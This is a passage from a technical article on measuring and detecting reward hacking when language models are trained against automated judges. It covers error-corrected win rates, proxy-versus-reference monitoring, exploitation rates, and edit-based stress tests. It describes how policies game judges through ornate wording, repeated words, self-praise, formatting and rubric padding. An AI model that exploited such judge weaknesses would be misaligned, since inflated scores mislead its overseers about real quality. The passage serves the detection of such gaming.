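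The problem also appears when the judge compares two models that were trained separately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Mistral Large to grade answers to biology questions from two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points. The correction increased the error, and a reader could not have detected this from the interval.

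The judge was much better at telling right from wrong answers for Qwen than for Gemma. Fiedler measures this by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. He recommends calculating this figure separately for each model and reporting the difference with its uncertainty. A large difference means that the same error rates can't be used for both models, but a small one doesn't prove that they can. On mathematics questions, the estimated differences were compatible with zero, yet correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were almost equal.

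Error rates therefore have to come from human labels on the trained policy's own outputs. A developer reporting results for several checkpoints needs a labeled sample from each.

### Combining the judge with a human audit

Once people have labelled a sample of the new policy's comparisons, there is a safer way to use the judge. Start with the people's win rate in the sample and use the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. The estimate is

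people's rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all pairs − judge's rate in the sample),

where λ is a weight chosen to minimize the uncertainty. For example, suppose people prefer the trained policy in 50% of the sampled pairs. The judge prefers it in 63% of the same pairs and in 65% of all pairs, so the sample was slightly unfavourable to the policy. With λ = 0.33, the estimate is 50% + 0.33 × 2 = 50.7%. This method is called PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead, although it overstated the lead at 14.9 points.

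If the judge is poor, λ is small and the estimate stays close to the human result. By the same calculation, a mediocre judge adds little information. With a sensitivity of 0.8, a specificity of 0.7 and a true rate of 70%, 200 human labels plus unlimited judged pairs are about as informative as 260 human labels alone. With the fooled judge in the example, they are about as informative as 222.

The sample of pairs that people label has to be random. If they see only the pairs where the judge has low confidence, they never see the bad stories that it picks with high confidence. Ameur and colleagues allow some kinds of pairs to be sampled more often, provided that every pair has a known chance of selection above zero and the analysis gives less weight to the oversampled kinds. The estimate is then unbiased even if the judge is badly wrong. In one of their simulations, labelling a random 12% of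 cases kept the average error at about 2 percentage points. Separate corrections for 48 kinds of output, based on 4,800 labels from other outputs, still had an average error of 7.7 points.

An ordinary 95% interval becomes unreliable if someone checks it after every case and stops the audit as soon as the result looks decisive. When Ameur and colleagues simulated checking after each of 3,000 cases, the intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the runs. The developer should fix the sample size in advance or use the wider intervals designed for repeated checking.

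### When people make mistakes too

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree or that a fixed rule settles their disagreements, and Ameur and colleagues treat expert labels as the truth. But hurried raters of fiction can mislabel it, at least if the target is what readers prefer after a careful reading.

It is possible to correct for these mistakes if they are unrelated to the judge's. Suppose each rater picks the story that careful readers would prefer 80% of the time, and the judge does so 90% of the time. The judge then matches a rater's choice on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of pairs, so it looks much worse than it is. If h is the rater's accuracy and m is the rate of matches, the judge's accuracy is

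(m + h − 1) / (2h − 1).

Here that gives (0.74 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6 = 90%. The earlier formula for agreement between raters gives the rater's accuracy if the raters' mistakes are also independent.

But this correction can easily overestimate the judge's accuracy if the judge and the rater make the same mistakes. A judge that is right only 80% of the time would also match the rater on 74% of pairs if their errors had a correlation of just 0.19, and the formula would still give 90%. Their errors could easily be this correlated if both the raters and the judge overrate impressive openings. For a small sample, having several people read more slowly and carefully is a better remedy than a formula.

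### Estimating errors from agreement alone

*Latent class models* estimate judges' errors without trusted labels. Dawid and Skene introduced a well-known version in 1979. It treats the right answer to each item as unknown and estimates the answers and error rates that best explain the votes. It typically starts with the majority vote as a first guess and estimates how often each judge departs from it. It then revises the answers, giving more reliable judges greater weight, and repeats these steps until the estimates barely change.

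A small example shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three judges make independent mistakes, and each is equally accurate whichever story is better. For a judge with accuracy a, let d = 2a − 1. If two judges agree on a share A of pairs, then 2A − 1 equals the product of their two values of d. Suppose that judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

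d₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

This makes d₁ = 0.8 and the first judge's accuracy 90%. The same method gives 80% and 70% for the other two. It needs no labeled pairs, but it assumes that the judges do better than chance, because judges that were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree just as often. Ameur and colleagues prove that three judges are also enough when sensitivity and specificity differ, and that two generally aren't.

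Suppose that all three judges share a bias. Each independently picks the more ornate story 90% of the time, and readers' preferences are unrelated to ornateness. Each pair of judges agrees on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of story pairs. The calculation again gives d = 0.8 for each judge, so the model's estimate of each judge's accuracy is 90%. But this is their accuracy at picking the more ornate story, because ornateness is the hidden property that explains their votes. They are right about readers' preferences only half the time.

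If the trained policy writes the more ornate story in 90% of pairs, the judges pick its story in 82%. The model adjusts this to 90%, although readers prefer the policy's stories only 50% of the time. Adding a fourth judge that picks readers' favourites 90% of the time doesn't solve the problem, because it would agree with each of the others on only half the pairs, and the model would estimate its accuracy at 50%, no better than guessing.

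Actual judges aren't this uniform, but correlated errors still cause problems in practice. On Kohli's main task, Dawid–Skene was right on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On another task it did slightly better than the majority, with 89.5% against 88.7%. Ameur and colleagues show how to report a range of possible answers for a given amount of dependence between judges. But the amount to allow for can't be estimated from the votes alone, so it has to come from human labels or other outside evidence.

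Asking one model many times is a poor substitute for asking several judges. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2026), seven open models each judged ten times whether an answer matched a reference. On the balanced half of the test, each model's ten verdicts on an item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent verdicts. A latent class model that treated the verdicts as independent underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, instructions and test set. None of its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers contained the value calculated from human labels.

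Adding a parameter for the correlation between a model's repeated answers raised the share of intervals containing the human-derived value to 90% on the balanced set, both for that error rate and for the share of correct answers. The improved model needs at least five answers per item, and it works poorly when the judge accepts bad answers nearly as often as good ones. Without labels, it also can't detect a judge that is wrong more often than right, and a policy that has learned to fool its judge makes the judge wrong more often.

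### What the true rate means when readers disagree

The correction formula assumes that each comparison has one right answer. If the target is a group's range of preferences, the "true rate" could mean either the share of pairs in which most readers prefer the trained policy or the chance that a randomly chosen reader prefers it on a randomly chosen pair.

Suppose 55% of readers prefer the trained policy's story in 60 of 100 pairs, and only 10% do in the other 40. A majority then prefers the policy's story in 60% of pairs, but a randomly chosen reader prefers it only 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 37% of the time. The policy wins by the first measure and loses by the second, even though nobody has made a mistake.

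The formula works for either meaning if the labels match that meaning. If the target is the majority's preference, each labelled pair needs enough readers to establish the majority. If the target is a random reader's preference, one randomly chosen reader per pair is enough, and sensitivity and specificity describe how well the judge predicts a random reader. Even the best possible judge will then have rates below 1, and correcting for "human error" would be a mistake because it would treat real differences in taste as noise. Because of rating indeterminacy, both measures can depend on how readers choose when they would accept either story.

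For most products, the random reader's preference is probably the more useful measure, because it reflects how strongly readers favour one policy in each pair. A report should state which measure it uses. The developer has to choose before collecting labels, because a single label per pair can't show what the majority prefers.

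## Comparing the proxy with the reference judge during training

Few developers can afford to collect new human labels at every checkpoint. It is cheaper to run a reference judge throughout training and collect human labels only for checkpoints that look suspicious.

Before training, the developer sets aside prompts that the policy will never train on. At every checkpoint, the policy answers all of them with the same sampling settings. The training judge and the reference judge both score the answers, and the developer plots each judge's average score against the training step.

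Both judges need to score the same answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading each answer against a rubric. Late in training, the model earned 98% of the available marks on its training questions, but the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave it 28% on a separate benchmark. Only about 40 points of that 70-point difference came from the change of judge. GPT-4o-mini gave the model 68.5% on the same benchmark, so the other 30 or so points came from the different questions and rubrics.

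### Plateaus, falls and widening gaps

A developer can also plot the proxy on the horizontal axis and the reference on the vertical axis, as *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* does. The researchers repeatedly adjusted the random noise from which the image generator FLUX makes a picture, to raise the picture's aesthetic score, which was the proxy. The generator's weights stayed the same, so rounds of adjustment stand in for checkpoints. They recorded two reference scores, HPSv2 and ImageReward, every 100 rounds, up to 500, and drew a dot for each set of scores. The dots moved steadily to the right and down, and the pictures developed cartoon-like artifacts. With a penalty that kept the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, all three scores ended higher. This kind of plot lets a developer compare two methods at the same proxy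 score, even if one learns faster.

With either plot, the direction of the reference score matters most:

| Reference score while the proxy rises | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Rises more slowly, so the gap widens | Part of the proxy's gain may be error | The judges use their scales differently |
| Levels off | Further training improves nothing that the reference judge can detect | The reference scale has reached its top, or the judge can't see the improvement |
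| Falls | The outputs are getting worse by the reference judge's standard | The reference judge's errors have changed, or its taste differs from the intended audience's |

A widening gap is the weakest of these signs. Suppose the training judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, the reference judge has 0.75 for both, and the true win rate rises from 50% to 70%. The measured win rate then rises from 50% to 68% with the training judge but only to 60% with the reference judge, an 8-point gap even though the policy has not gamed either judge. If the proxy comes from a reward model with arbitrary units, the size of the gap is meaningless.

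A fall in the reference score is better evidence. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge with a fixed bias scores every checkpoint too high or too low by the same amount, which can't make a rising curve fall. Fixed sensitivity and specificity can't either, as long as the judge does better than chance. In their medical run, both judges' scores on the benchmark rose until about step 240, when the reference score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the reference score had dropped to about 28%, while the training judge's score had risen to 72%. In a science run, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

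Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning fails if the reference judge's errors change along with the policy, so they also looked at the answers. Late in training, the answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about organization but contain little information. The disagreements between the judges were also almost all in one direction. At step 600 of the medical run, 41.5% of the criteria were accepted by GPT-4o-mini but rejected by the reference judge, and only 2.5% were rejected by GPT-4o-mini but accepted by the reference judge.

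In story writing, for example, the target is a matter of taste. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a language model for 200 steps on a LitBench reward model, which predicts Reddit readers' votes. They tested checkpoints on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a benchmark that another language model grades. The reward kept rising, but the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The benchmark's judge may well rate stories differently from Reddit readers, but it's hard to believe that either would rate stories higher for using that word every time.

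Baldo and colleagues also repeated the training with a second language model that read 32 outputs every five steps and named habits the reward model seemed to favour, which were then penalized. This time the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, although the reward model's score was lower than before. The improvement supports the view that the habits contributed to the decline. A developer can also count such habits at each checkpoint without penalizing them. In a similar experiment on counselling, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60% when that opening was not penalized.

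The fall from the peak is easy to overestimate because the peak is the highest of several noisy scores, so it is partly luck. To avoid this, a developer can find the peak checkpoint using half of the prompts and measure the fall on the other half. Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints also makes the final score more reliable. In their story experiment, Baldo and colleagues report an average of 56.0 for steps 150 to 200, which makes the decline look a little smaller.

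### Dating the start of gaming

In the HPSv2 run from the opening example, Wang and colleagues place the start of the collapse in picture quality at about step 160. The starting point is usually debatable in such cases because nobody knows the true quality of the outputs. A different group, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by giving the judge a known weakness. They added 0.5 to the score of any answer with a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and also recorded the score without the bonus.

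They count gaming as starting at the first step where the gap between the proxy's and the reference judge's scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature both pass set thresholds. The policy learned to exploit the weakness in six of eight runs, but the start ranged from step 68 to step 478, so a run that shows no gaming at step 200 may still develop it later. The policy tended to exploit features sooner if they often accompanied good answers at the beginning of training, perhaps because training reinforced them along with whatever made those answers good.

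Wang, Hao and colleagues also asked a language-model agent to use the training record to find when the gaming started. The record included the answers and their scores but not the score without the bonus. The best version was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. This is consistent with Moya and colleagues' proof that a training record can't reveal accepted errors, because the agent has to assume that self-praise isn't part of a good answer. It would raise the same alarm if users wanted self-praise. All six runs contained gaming, so the result doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms.

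### Holding the rubric fixed

The reference score can fall because the training judge misapplied the rubric or because the rubric had the wrong criteria, and the drop doesn't show which. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI tested these two explanations separately.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the training judge decided whether the answer met each criterion. The reward was the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight. In each subject, one run used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Compared with a reference panel on answers from the untrained model, the weak judge wrongly accepted about 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science criteria, while the strong judge wrongly accepted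 about 5% in each subject.

The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, its members graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions in each subject, using the same rubrics as the training judge. A criterion counted towards the reference score only if all three members accepted it. Because the training judge's score and the reference score use the same answers and rubrics, a growing gap between them suggests that the training judge is the cause.

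When the training judge was weak, its score rose sharply in both subjects, but the reference score levelled off. In medicine, the reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. In science, it went from 0.30 to 0.36 and then 0.35. When the training judge was strong, the two scores stayed close throughout.

### The exploitation rate

Average scores include everything the policy could do before training. To find out whether its latest gains are real, the researchers look only at criteria that the training judge accepts now but rejected at the previous checkpoint. The *exploitation rate* is

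weight of the newly accepted criteria that all three reference judges reject / weight of all newly accepted criteria.

Here is an invented example for one answer about a medicine:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 200 | Training judge, step 225 | Reference judges accepting, step 225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how the medicine works | 5 | Rejects | Rejects | 0 of 3 |
| Gives the correct dose | 4 | Rejects | Accepts | 3 of 3 |
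| Lists three side effects | 3 | Rejects | Accepts | 0 of 3 |
| Says when to see a doctor, and why | 2 | Rejects | Accepts | 0 of 3 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Rejects | Accepts | 1 of 3 |

The last four criteria are newly accepted and have a total weight of 10. All three reference judges reject the side effects and the advice about seeing a doctor, which have a combined weight of 5, so the exploitation rate is 50%. Plain language doesn't count as an error because one reference judge accepts it. If a majority were enough to reject a criterion, the rate would be 60%. The real calculation combines the criteria from all 300 questions.

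With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger medical policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate with the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The researchers trained only once in each setting, so chance could account for some of the differences, but the rise appeared in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

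A rising rate doesn't necessarily mean that the policy is exploiting the judge more. Suppose that between two early checkpoints a policy gains deserved credit on eight criteria and undeserved credit on five, all with equal weight. The rate is 5/13, or 38%. If it later gains deserved credit on only three more and undeserved credit on another five, the rate is 5/8, or 63%, although the number of errors hasn't changed. Some errors would appear even if the policy had stopped learning, because it writes new answers at each checkpoint and the judge sometimes errs in their favour. It therefore helps to report the number of undeserved credits alongside the rate. Still, a rate of 65% means that most of the policy's latest credit is undeserved by the panel's standard.

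The researchers also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training judge nor a panel member, graded the responses. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain, though the paper's text gives 25%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at step 450.

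All the graders in these comparisons are language models, and OpenAI made GPT-4.1, both training judges and one member of the panel. The only human check used about 3,200 criteria in each subject that experts had marked as met or unmet. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights the two verdicts equally. The strong training judge did about as well as the panel, scoring about 80 in both subjects, and the weak judge was only four to six points behind. This check used answers from GPT-4 models, so it doesn't show how well the panel grades answers from a policy that has learned to get high scores from a judge.

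### Three ways to earn undeserved credit

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge accepted a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main groups. The examples below are invented, to show how the same errors might look when a judge grades a story:

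| The judge's error | Share of cases | Example with a story |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of what the criterion asks for | 36.0% | The opening should establish a setting and a conflict, but it has only a setting |
| Treats something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The narrator should say why she leaves, but the judge guesses the reason from her mood |
| Accepts something similar or merely on the same topic | 29.4% | The ending should show forgiveness, but it shows only a friendly conversation |

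The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and hardly changed during training. The researchers conclude that these errors reflect general difficulties in checking rubrics rather than weaknesses of one model. They may be right, though some of the similarity could come from having GPT-5.4 describe every case. Rubric writers can prevent some errors of the first type by splitting a criterion with two requirements into two criteria.

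### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Having three models check every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. The same paper proposes a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no judge.

The method relies on the fact that a policy can satisfy a rubric much better when it can read the rubric. With the rubric in its instructions, the medical policy trained with the weak judge scored between 0.75 and 0.83 with the reference panel at every checkpoint tested. Without the rubric, it never scored above 0.38. Successful training should teach the policy to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would write with it.

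To measure this, the researchers have the policy write ten answers to each test question with the rubric in view. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric, averaging over the tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. The gap is

average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric.

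For example, if the typical token has a probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it, the gap is log(0.45/0.60) = −0.29. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.54, the gap shrinks to −0.11. The gap with its sign reversed estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's answers with the rubric and those without it. When the policy starts learning tricks that raise the judge's score but wouldn't appear in an answer written to the rubric, the gap should stop closing or widen again.

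In each of the four runs, the correlation between the gap and the reference score was between 0.91 and 0.97. But any two curves that rise quickly and then flatten will have a high correlation, so the timing of the peaks is a better test. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the highest reference score. The training judge's score was highest at or just before the end of training, so with a weak judge it gave no useful signal to stop.

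The researchers calculated how much reference score a developer would lose by using each signal to choose a checkpoint. For the three sizes of medical policy trained with the weak judge, the loss was at most 0.13% with the gap and between 0.45% and 1.81% with the training judge's score, so using the better signal made fairly little difference in these runs. For the smallest policy, the researchers report that the gap and the reference score peaked at the same step, 250. But another table gives almost identical reference scores at steps 250 and 350, 0.3789 and 0.3792, so the exact match is partly luck.

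Longer answers don't explain the pattern. Answers grew more with the weak judge than with the strong one, yet the gap stopped closing only with the weak judge.

A developer can also use the self-internalization gap to choose a checkpoint and keep the reference judge for the final comparison. But the gap needs a written rubric, so it wouldn't work with a reward model like the one from LitBench, which only gives a score. It also can't reveal a bad rubric, because it measures how well the policy has learned to follow the rubric it was given.

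### When the rubric rewards the wrong things

In the medical run with the strong judge, the self-internalization gap kept closing and the reference score kept rising. By these measures, training had gone well. The researchers then asked the three panel models to compare answers from the trained and original models, with and without the rubric.

The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. The paper's detailed count, which leaves out ties, instead gives 86.3% and 82.2% of 432 prompts. On 304 of those prompts (70%), the majority preferred the trained model's answer with the rubric and the original model's answer without it.

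The rubric-free judges also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers attribute this to the rubrics mostly rewarding an answer for including things. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature made up 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether the answer is correct or avoids something undesirable. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could be misleading or tedious.

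The changes during training fit this account. The trained model met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, but it met slightly fewer of the criteria for correctness and avoidance, down from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers also became nearly three times as long. Among answers to the same question from different checkpoints, those that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. The share of claims that were false hardly varied with the number of criteria met, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims.

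This evidence is correlational, as the researchers say. A direct test would be to change the rubric weights, retrain the model and check whether the rubric-free judges still prefer the original. They list such experiments as future work.

The judges' instructions may also explain part of the result, because they made a preference for shorter answers more likely. The "rubric-free" judges did have criteria, including conciseness, and were instructed to rank a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. They also had to mark factual correctness by the number of errors, so an answer three times as long with the same proportion of false claims would get a lower mark. That could be the right way to grade medical advice.

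The disagreement was smaller on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the rubric weight goes to correctness and avoidance. On 33% of prompts, the judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric but the original model when they didn't, compared with 70% in the earlier comparison. This is what we would expect if the researchers' explanation is right, although the questions and the rubric writers also differed.

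Despite these doubts, a developer who trains with a rubric should make both comparisons. Scoring the answers with a better judge and the same rubric tests the training judge. Having people or models judge the answers without the rubric tests whether they like the answers for reasons the rubric leaves out.

The second comparison is harder to interpret when the model writes stories. In medicine, a doctor can check the claims in the longer answers and so settle at least part of the disagreement. If a rubric rewards sensory detail and the rubric-free judges find the trained model's stories overwritten, there are no facts to check, and the developer has to ask the intended readers.

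## Testing the proxy with controlled edits

When two judges disagree about a policy's later stories, a controlled edit can identify the feature that divides them, which the scores alone don't show. The developer changes one thing in a story and has the training judge score both versions. If the same plot scores two points higher in grander words, a policy could learn to exploit that.

The method needs two kinds of edit. One changes something that shouldn't matter, such as whether an answer uses bullet points, and the score should stay about the same. The other damages something that should matter, such as the scene in a mystery that explains the crime, and the score should fall. A judge that rates every story 7 out of 10 would pass the first test but fail the second.

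### From a suspicion to a number

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the features that the policy may be exploiting.
2. Write edits that add or remove each feature and change as little else as possible.
3. Have people check that the meaning and the quality have survived, or, for a damaging edit, that the damage is real.
4. Score both versions with the training judge, using the same instructions as in training.
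5. Compare the change in score with the change from a harmless edit of about the same size.

The obvious habits to test are those that have become more common since training began, such as using the word "galactic" in Baldo and colleagues' stories. The last step includes a harmless edit because any rewriting can change a score slightly. For pictures, pairs of clean and flawed images can replace the damaging edit.

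Here are some invented results for 200 stories from a trained policy, scored out of 10:

| Edit | What a good judge would do | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the ornate opening in other ornate words | Keep the score the same | −0.1 |
| Rewrite the ornate opening in plain words that readers like equally well | Keep the score the same | −0.6 |
| Cut the scene that explains the ending | Lower the score | −0.1 |

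The plain opening lowers the average score by half a point more than the harmless rewrite does, and the missing scene lowers it by no more than the harmless rewrite. If the changes vary by about one point from story to story, each average has a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is unlikely to explain the half-point difference.

These results reveal a weakness in the judge, but the policy may not have exploited it. To find out, the developer counts ornate openings before and after training. Suppose their share rose from 20% to 90% while the average score rose from 6.0 to 7.5. If the judge gives ornate openings a bonus of 0.5 points, they account for 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 points, or about 23% of the gain. The rest could be real progress or a trick that isn't on the list. This calculation assumes that the bonus is the same for stories written before and after training, which the developer can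 check by editing some of each.

### Nonsense that scores well

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, used edits to test how OpenAI's GPT models judge prose. The news agency AFP reported in the Malay Mail in March 2026 that he started with three flat sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He then repeatedly asked the models to rate the literary quality of each version out of 10.

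Heilig tested models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4 and found that they consistently gave nonsense higher ratings, even with reasoning switched on. The models gave a high rating to one of the most extreme versions, which began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". Adding nonsense to an argument also changed how they evaluated the argument, sometimes favourably and sometimes unfavourably.

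Heilig's research had not been through peer review at the time, and the AFP report gives no average ratings or sample sizes, so it is hard to tell how large the effect is. The edits also change two things at once, because they add literary-sounding words and remove the sense. The original text is so dull that a judge might reasonably prefer almost anything livelier. Four versions of each text would separate the two effects, as in this table of invented ratings:

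| | Makes sense | Makes no sense |
|---|---|---|
| Plain words | 4 | 2 |
| Literary words | 7 | 7 |

In these ratings, literary wording adds three points to a text that makes sense. Removing the sense lowers the score by two points when the wording is plain, but not when it is literary. This failure to penalize literary nonsense is the more serious weakness, since many readers would agree that a well-written sentence deserves extra marks as long as it means something.

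Henry Shevlin, of the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told AFP that it wasn't clear to him that people are so different from language models. An earlier experiment suggests that people do better with short statements. In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023), language models rated the profundity of sentences that sound deep but mean very little at 3.70 on average, while people rated it at 2.56, on a scale with a midpoint of 3. But two of the ten prompts tested removed the bias in GPT-4, and the models tested are now several generations old.

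Shevlin's point may be stronger for literary prose. The newsletter essay *The Easy Promise of Hidden Revelations* cites the critic B. R. Myers, who argued in *The Atlantic* in 2001 that much admired literary prose "demands to be read quickly" and fails when the reader slows down. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, observe that people in controlled studies often rate machine-made works above human ones, although the machine-made works can seem hollow. Neither source shows that people would rate Heilig's sentences highly. Asking readers to rate the same edited texts would show whether they do. A developer should run that test anyway, because if readers share the judge's weakness, the developer will need slower readers as well as a better judge.

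After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI modified the model to recognize them. If he is right, those phrases no longer measure the weakness, so developers should write their own edits and keep them private.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

Heilig tested finished models, whereas *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) describes a test that edits outputs automatically during training. For each output, the Evaluator Stress Test makes five format edits, such as turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, and keeps the length within 5% of the original. It also makes five content edits, which paraphrase the text or extract its key information without changing the layout.

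Let Δ_fmt be the original's score minus the average score of the format edits, and Δ_cnt the original's score minus the average score of the content edits. The test combines them in a ratio,

G = Δ_fmt / (Δ_fmt + Δ_cnt + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If changing the layout costs an answer far more than changing the wording, G is high, and the layout probably earned much of the score. The test flags values above about 0.6.

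Akter and colleagues give two examples. In the first, the judge gave a summary 8.1 out of 10 and people gave it 7.9. Δ_fmt was 0.08 and Δ_cnt was 0.15, so G is 0.08/0.23 = 0.35. In the second, the summary was repetitive but full of bullet points and headings. The judge gave it 8.2 and people gave it 5.1. Δ_fmt was 0.31 and Δ_cnt was −0.12, so G is 0.31/0.19 = 1.63.

Akter and colleagues define G as lying between 0 and 1, but G is 1.63 in their second example, and nothing in their appendices keeps it in that range. The ratio becomes erratic when the two changes have opposite signs. With a Δ_fmt of 0.10, G is 10 if Δ_cnt is −0.09 and −10 if Δ_cnt is −0.11, so a difference of 0.02 turns a strong warning into none. Reversing both signs also leaves G the same. An answer that would gain 0.31 from a different layout and lose 0.12 from a paraphrase also gets 1.63, even though its layout is lowering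 its score.

Using absolute values would keep the ratio between 0 and 1. The two summaries would then score 0.72 and 0.35, which are still on opposite sides of the threshold. Reporting the two changes separately would be simpler.

A more basic problem is that the content edits must pass the same check as the format edits, which confirms that the meaning is unchanged. They therefore measure whether the judge reacts to new wording, not whether it reacts to worse content. An ideal judge of summaries would ignore both kinds of edit, so G would be the ratio of two small random numbers. For example, if Δ_fmt is 0.02 and Δ_cnt is 0.005, G is 0.8, and the test flags an answer whose score hardly moved. Adding edits that remove a key fact or introduce an error would measure how the judge reacts to worse content.

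The check is worth copying. It uses one model to measure how similar the two versions are and another to test whether each follows from the other. About 94% of format edits and 92% of content edits passed, and people judged the versions equivalent in 87% of a sample. The false alarm rate was 18.3% for format edits that failed the check, compared with 6.2% for those that passed.

Akter and colleagues also prove that a high G guarantees a minimum gap between the judge's score and the true one. With a threshold of 0.6 and their allowance of 0.15 for imperfect edits, that minimum is at most 1.5 × Δ_cnt − 0.15. For the repetitive summary it is −0.33, which is negative and so doesn't guarantee any gap. The proof also relies on the unstated assumption that the judge doesn't underrate the reformatted answers.

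### How well it detected gaming

The trial covered four tasks: summarizing posts, following instructions, refusing unsafe requests and answering questions at length with citations. Three people labelled each of 1,200 instances as gaming or not, and they found gaming in 17.1% of them. The system's reported precision was 74.2% (the share of its alarms that people agreed with), and its reported recall was 78.6% (the share of the gaming that it caught). These rates imply that it caught about 161 of 205 cases, missed 44 and raised 56 false alarms.

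The paper gives two different overall results. In the main text, F1, which combines precision and recall, is 0.763. Tables in the appendix give 71.7% precision, 75.2% recall and an F1 of 0.734. The main-text figures are identical to those for summaries judged by GPT-4, which had the best result of the eight combinations in the table, so they can't be the overall average. The average F1 across all 32 combinations of task, model size, training method and judge is 0.744, which matches neither version. Akter and colleagues don't explain the difference. It would change the number of cases caught by only about seven, but the lower figures are safer to quote.

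Both versions describe three detectors working together. One uses the edits, another tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and people's, and the third looks for right answers with invalid reasoning. Without the edits, F1 falls from 0.734 to 0.694, so they help, but only modestly. They also detect more than the features used to tune them, since F1 was 0.709 at the same threshold with three new kinds of edit, including changing the tone and reordering sentences.

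Some evidence also suggests that the alarms were useful. When they triggered changes to training, such as a penalty for exploitative formatting, the human win rate rose from 52.1% to 60.4%. With the same extra computing but no detector, it rose only to 54.2%.

The edits missed most gaming that didn't depend on format. Akter and colleagues built test cases with invented facts stated confidently, flattering agreement and made-up citations, and the edits detected only 12% to 18% of them. Putting a false claim in bullet points doesn't change the claim, so the judge still accepts it.

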